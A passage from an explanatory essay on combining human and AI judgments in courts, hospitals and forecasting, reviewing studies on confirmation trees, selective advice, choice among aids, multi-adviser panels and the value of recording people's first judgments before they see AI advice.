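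People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of those cases.

### Where the tree fails

When the AI was wrong, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time, whereas people working alone were right on about 69% of all cases. Cases that mislead an AI evidently tend to mislead people too. If the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, nobody reviews the case. They did so on about 10% of cases, compared with the 7% or so expected if their errors had been unrelated.

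The tree also relies on the AI more than people do when they only see its advice. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree's accuracy was 12 points lower than that of people with advice and 17 points lower than that of people without it. If two hospitals use the tree with the same AI, and people are right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%, as before, each hospital errs on 17.4% of cases. Even though their doctors judge separately, both hospitals err on the same case 5.8% of the time, almost twice the 3.0% expected if their errors were unrelated, because they share the AI's vote.

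The calculation for the two hospitals assumes that people's errors are unrelated. The reanalysis did not depend on that assumption, because it used real answers, including whatever errors people shared. But nobody in the reanalysis worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, and might look harder or try to guess the software's answer.

The tree needed a second person on 20–49% of cases. That would save work in a breast-screening programme where two people already read each mammogram, but a court where one judge sets bail by telephone would need another judge on call. Weak performers did 17 points better with the tree than with advice when a strong performer broke the ties, but 1 point worse when another weak performer did. The tree is also a poor choice when staff can barely do the task. Volunteers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the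 time and the AI 87%, and three ways of showing them the AI's answer with an explanation or its accuracy worked better than the tree.

The tree gives each vote equal weight, but the method in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) gives contributors different weights, which takes a lot of past data, according to Berger and colleagues. The study combined diagnoses of written patient cases and found that groups that included both people and AI models were the most accurate. Berger and colleagues also cite it as evidence that people's decisions are more like one another's than like a machine's. That is a reason for a hospital to add a model to a group of doctors instead of another doctor. A small clinic without several doctors per case, or without enough past cases to set the weights, could not use the method.

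### Advice only when it is likely to help

A tiebreaker takes extra labour. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) instead kept a single decision-maker and showed that person advice less often. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the chance that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm also made an estimate, and a second program used both estimates and the defendant's details to predict which would be closer to the truth. Workers saw the algorithm's estimate, and could revise their own, only when the program predicted that the algorithm would be closer.

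The researchers trained the second program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, for defendants whose behaviour on release was known. In the new experiment, it chose correctly whether to show the advice in 74% of cases. The table compares the five groups. The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score of final estimates | Weight on advice when they saw it |
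|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| On every case | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the program expected it to help (37% of cases) | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The last group shows the most that better timing could achieve, since no real program knows the outcome in advance. Selective advice cut the average squared error by only about 5% compared with constant advice. People gave advice much more weight when they saw it less often. Multiplying that weight by how often people saw the advice gives about 0.30 for the selective group and 0.32 for the group that always saw it. By this rough measure, the algorithm influenced both groups' estimates about equally, but selective advice put more of the influence where it helped.

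Selective advice also preserved people's useful habit of estimating zero risk in some cases. Without advice, participants gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never gave zero. People who saw its estimate on every case almost stopped giving zero, even in their first estimates, while the selective group still did so 11.0% of the time.

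Noti and Chen measured how much the distribution of people's first estimates differed from the algorithm's, on a scale where zero means the two are identical. The difference was 0.92 for people who never saw advice, 0.47 for the selective group and 0.32 for the group that always saw it. Selective advice therefore only partly protected people's own way of estimating. These figures directly measure how far people's judgments drifted towards the algorithm's, but they don't show whether people were wrong about the same defendants.

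A court might reject the method because of the errors that remained. When estimates above 30% counted as high risk, the group that saw advice selectively missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for the group that always saw it. But the selective group wrongly flagged 23% of the other defendants, compared with 38%. The second program also needs past estimates with known outcomes, which a court lacks for people it detained. Reviewing selected pairs, as in the apartment experiment, needs no outcomes but pulls people towards the majority. A detained defendant could also object that the judge saw the score in his case but not in someone else's.

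### Different aids for different people

Atwell and Twyman tested whether groups do better when their members choose among several aids. The aids were displays of information, not AI advisers. In December 2021, 947 Americans predicted an inflation figure that the government was about to publish. The three aids were a graph of a statistical forecast, a written summary from the Federal Reserve, and a chart of price changes for food, energy and other goods. In a second experiment, 1,298 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl, with aids such as a picture of a larger bowl and its exact count.

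Inflation turned out to be 6.8%, and the bowl held 488 candies.

| | Average inflation prediction | Group's squared error | Average individual squared error | Average candy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.1% | 2.75 | 13.4 | 313 |
| One aid, assigned at random | 8.7% | 3.47 | 34.9 | 430 |
| One aid, own choice | 8.0% | 1.38 | 22.5 | 527 |
| One or more aids, own choice | 7.8% | 1.01 | 15.4 | 536 |

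In both experiments, groups whose members chose their own aids came closer to the truth than groups with randomly assigned aids. Atwell and Twyman call this "metawisdom" and credit it largely to the variety of errors from using different aids, but the inflation figures suggest another explanation. Choosing made the predictions more alike. Their spread, which is the gap between the individual and group errors, was 21.2 when people chose an aid and 31.5 when aids were assigned. The group improved because individual error fell by more than the spread did, from 34.9 to 22.5. Random aids also left the inflation group further from the truth than no aid, though they helped a great deal with the candies.

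A manager who knew which aid was best would have done better to give it to everyone than to offer a choice. People assigned the Federal Reserve summary had a group error of 0.04, compared with 19.83 for those assigned the chart of price changes. With the candies, two of the three aids would each have done better than free choice. Offering a choice therefore helps an institution that cannot tell in advance which aid is bad, because it avoids giving a bad one to everyone.

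The researchers measured how much people's answers varied, but not whether the same people erred together across many cases, because each result in the table rests on a single question. An institution gains from the variety only if somebody combines the judgments. A patient has one doctor at a time and gets no benefit from the better aid that another doctor chose. A court would have good reason not to let each judge pick a risk score, since a defendant's release would then depend even more on which judge was on duty.

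### Three advisers or five

An institution could show each person several AI advisers instead of giving different people different ones. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 Japanese online workers one, three or five AI advisers. They predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. For each of 50 cases, they answered, read every adviser's prediction and short explanation, then answered again. Each adviser was a simple program that was right on 70% of cases.

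People were right on 70.6% of the income cases with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating cases, the typical participant's accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending cases, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the advisers' errors had been unrelated, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were programs that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. People also didn't simply follow the majority. The table shows how often they changed an answer that contradicted the majority of five advisers.

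| Split among the five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

After seeing five advisers split 3–2, people were less confident than before on the income and reoffending cases, and no more accurate on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, which they think explains why five advisers did not help. But each combination of task and panel size had only about 30 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the extra two advisers.

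Unanimous advice was hard to resist even when it was wrong. On the income cases, people kept a correct first answer only 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted it, but 60% of the time when one adviser agreed with it. So a single dissenter helps people keep some correct answers, but a panel of leading language models may not include one, because the models often err together.

The researchers measured how much participants relied on the advisers, but not whether participants came to agree with one another. They also drew each participant's advisers at random from a pool. An institution would probably show all its staff the same panel, which would spread the panel's mistakes more evenly among them. Reading three explanations for every case also takes time that an office allowing five minutes per case would refuse to give. If it gave its staff the panel anyway, they might look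 only at the majority opinion, which would be like having a single adviser.

### Recording a first judgment

The confirmation tree, selective advice and the AI panels all begin with a person's own answer. An institution could adopt just this step by having staff record a judgment before they see the advice, then revise it if they want to. The record would show changes that an override rate misses, such as a prison validator first writing "high" and then accepting the computer's "low".

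A group may also do better by combining its members' first judgments instead of their revised ones, as Estimize did with its blind forecasts. An institution that records first judgments but uses only the final ones loses much of the benefit of having people think separately.

People who answer before seeing advice may keep a wrong answer or make a good one worse. They tend to stay close to the answer they have already given, a form of *anchoring*, which is why people in Berger and colleagues' data rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. The radiologists who scored prostate scans before seeing the software's output also kept nearly all their scores. Noti and Chen found the opposite error when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people estimated defendants' risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate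 was more accurate than the algorithm's, and people made about a third of those estimates worse after seeing the advice.

Over time, even the judgment people make before seeing the advice may stop being separate from it. The participants who saw the algorithm's estimate only after making their own in each case still began to make first estimates that resembled the algorithm's within 50 cases. A judge who has used a risk score for years may record a first judgment that already reflects the score's tendencies, including its errors.

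This drift may also have affected the results for the confirmation tree. In three of the ten data sets (deepfakes, rearrest and one of the two on skin lesions), the "unaided" answers came from people who saw the AI's answer right after judging each case. If their answers had drifted towards the AI's, the tree was combining judgments that were less separate than they seemed. The other data sets include people who had no AI advice, or who judged every case before any advice appeared.

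Asking staff to record a judgment before they see the AI's advice adds little work if they would have studied the case anyway, but much more if the software is meant to shorten that study. A screening programme that bought AI to reduce its radiologists' reading would be unlikely to ask them to read each mammogram both without the software and with it. A court could avoid the extra step by showing judges a prediction without a recommendation, as Kentucky once did, but every judge would still see the same prediction before deciding.

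Officials may also resist because a record of their first judgment removes some of the protection from blame that they get by following a recommendation. If an official changed a correct answer to match the software, the record would show it, and a lawyer could request that record after something went wrong. Some officials might respond by writing vague first judgments or by checking the software before they write anything down, and the institution would then have a full set of first judgments that were not separate.
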